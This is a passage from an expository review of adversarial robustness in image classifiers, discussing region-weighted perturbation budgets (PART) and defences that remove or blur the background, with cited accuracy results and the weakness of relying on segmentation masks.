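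A wrong mask does little harm in PART because it only changes a pixel's budget between 7 and 8. This may also be why different ways of computing the map gave nearly the same results. The map comes from the classifier, so if the classifier relies on water to recognise ships, PART treats the water as important. The PART paper shows heatmaps in which the method moved the classifier's focus towards a horse, but in Moayeri and colleagues' study, saliency maps failed to show large differences in how much classifiers relied on the background. A better test would add noise to each region and score the results with their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS).

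All of these networks are well below the best robust classifiers of 2024, which reached over 70% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The benefit of regional budgets might be smaller or larger at that level.

### Removing or blurring the background

One defence against perturbations hidden in the background is to remove the background before classification. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tested this on photographs of ten kinds of object, such as chairs, boats and sheep. It trained one ResNet-18 on whole pictures, one on the box around the object and one on the object alone against a dark background. Their accuracies on clean pictures were 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%, respectively.

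The network trained on the object alone was also the most robust to one-step attacks and to five steps of PGD, especially at larger budgets. Robustness rose further when the researchers removed any perturbation that fell on the dark background. The test set had only 300 pictures, and none of the networks was adversarially trained, but the same pattern appeared for simple pictures of digits and clothes.

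Part of the benefit may come simply from having fewer input values. The objects filled about 19% of the frame, so the mask removed about four fifths of the values an attacker could change. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) cites a result that the perturbation size a classifier can withstand is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of input values. By that rule, a classifier that kept 19% of the values could withstand perturbations about $1/\sqrt{0.19}\approx2.3$ times as large, regardless of which part of the image those values came from.

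That study combined masks with adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by 21.8% on everyday photographs but only by 1.7% on traffic signs, perhaps because the signs fill most of the picture. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that combining background removal with edge detection helped on digits and clothes. *Heat and Blur* (2020) keeps the object's outlines sharp and blurs everything else rather than removing it, because the background's colours and broad textures still help the classifier. More blur removes more of the perturbation but also lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

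Even with a perfect mask, an attacker can still perturb the object, which did more damage than perturbing the background in Menn and colleagues' experiment. Removing the background also discards context that people, and probably classifiers, need to recognize small objects. Training a network to choose what to hide doesn't fully solve the problem either. With its masks on, Formby and colleagues' noise-masking network correctly classified only 2.1% of ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, many of which show objects in unusual surroundings.

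The larger problem is that these defences need a mask for every new picture, including attacked ones. *Contemplating real-world object classification* takes its masks from the dataset, where an attacker could not change them, and calls its results an upper bound. The attention-mask study leaves generating masks automatically to future work. In practice, a segmentation model would have to produce the mask, and attackers can fool segmentation models too. If a perturbation makes the model outline the branch instead of the bird, a defence that deletes the background will delete the bird, and even a perfect classifier could not recognise it. Blurring the background does less harm than deleting it, since a blurred bird may still be recognisable.

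PART and salient-information-preserving training avoid this risk because they use masks only during training. Anyone testing a defence that removes the background should let the attacker design one perturbation against the segmentation model and the classifier together.
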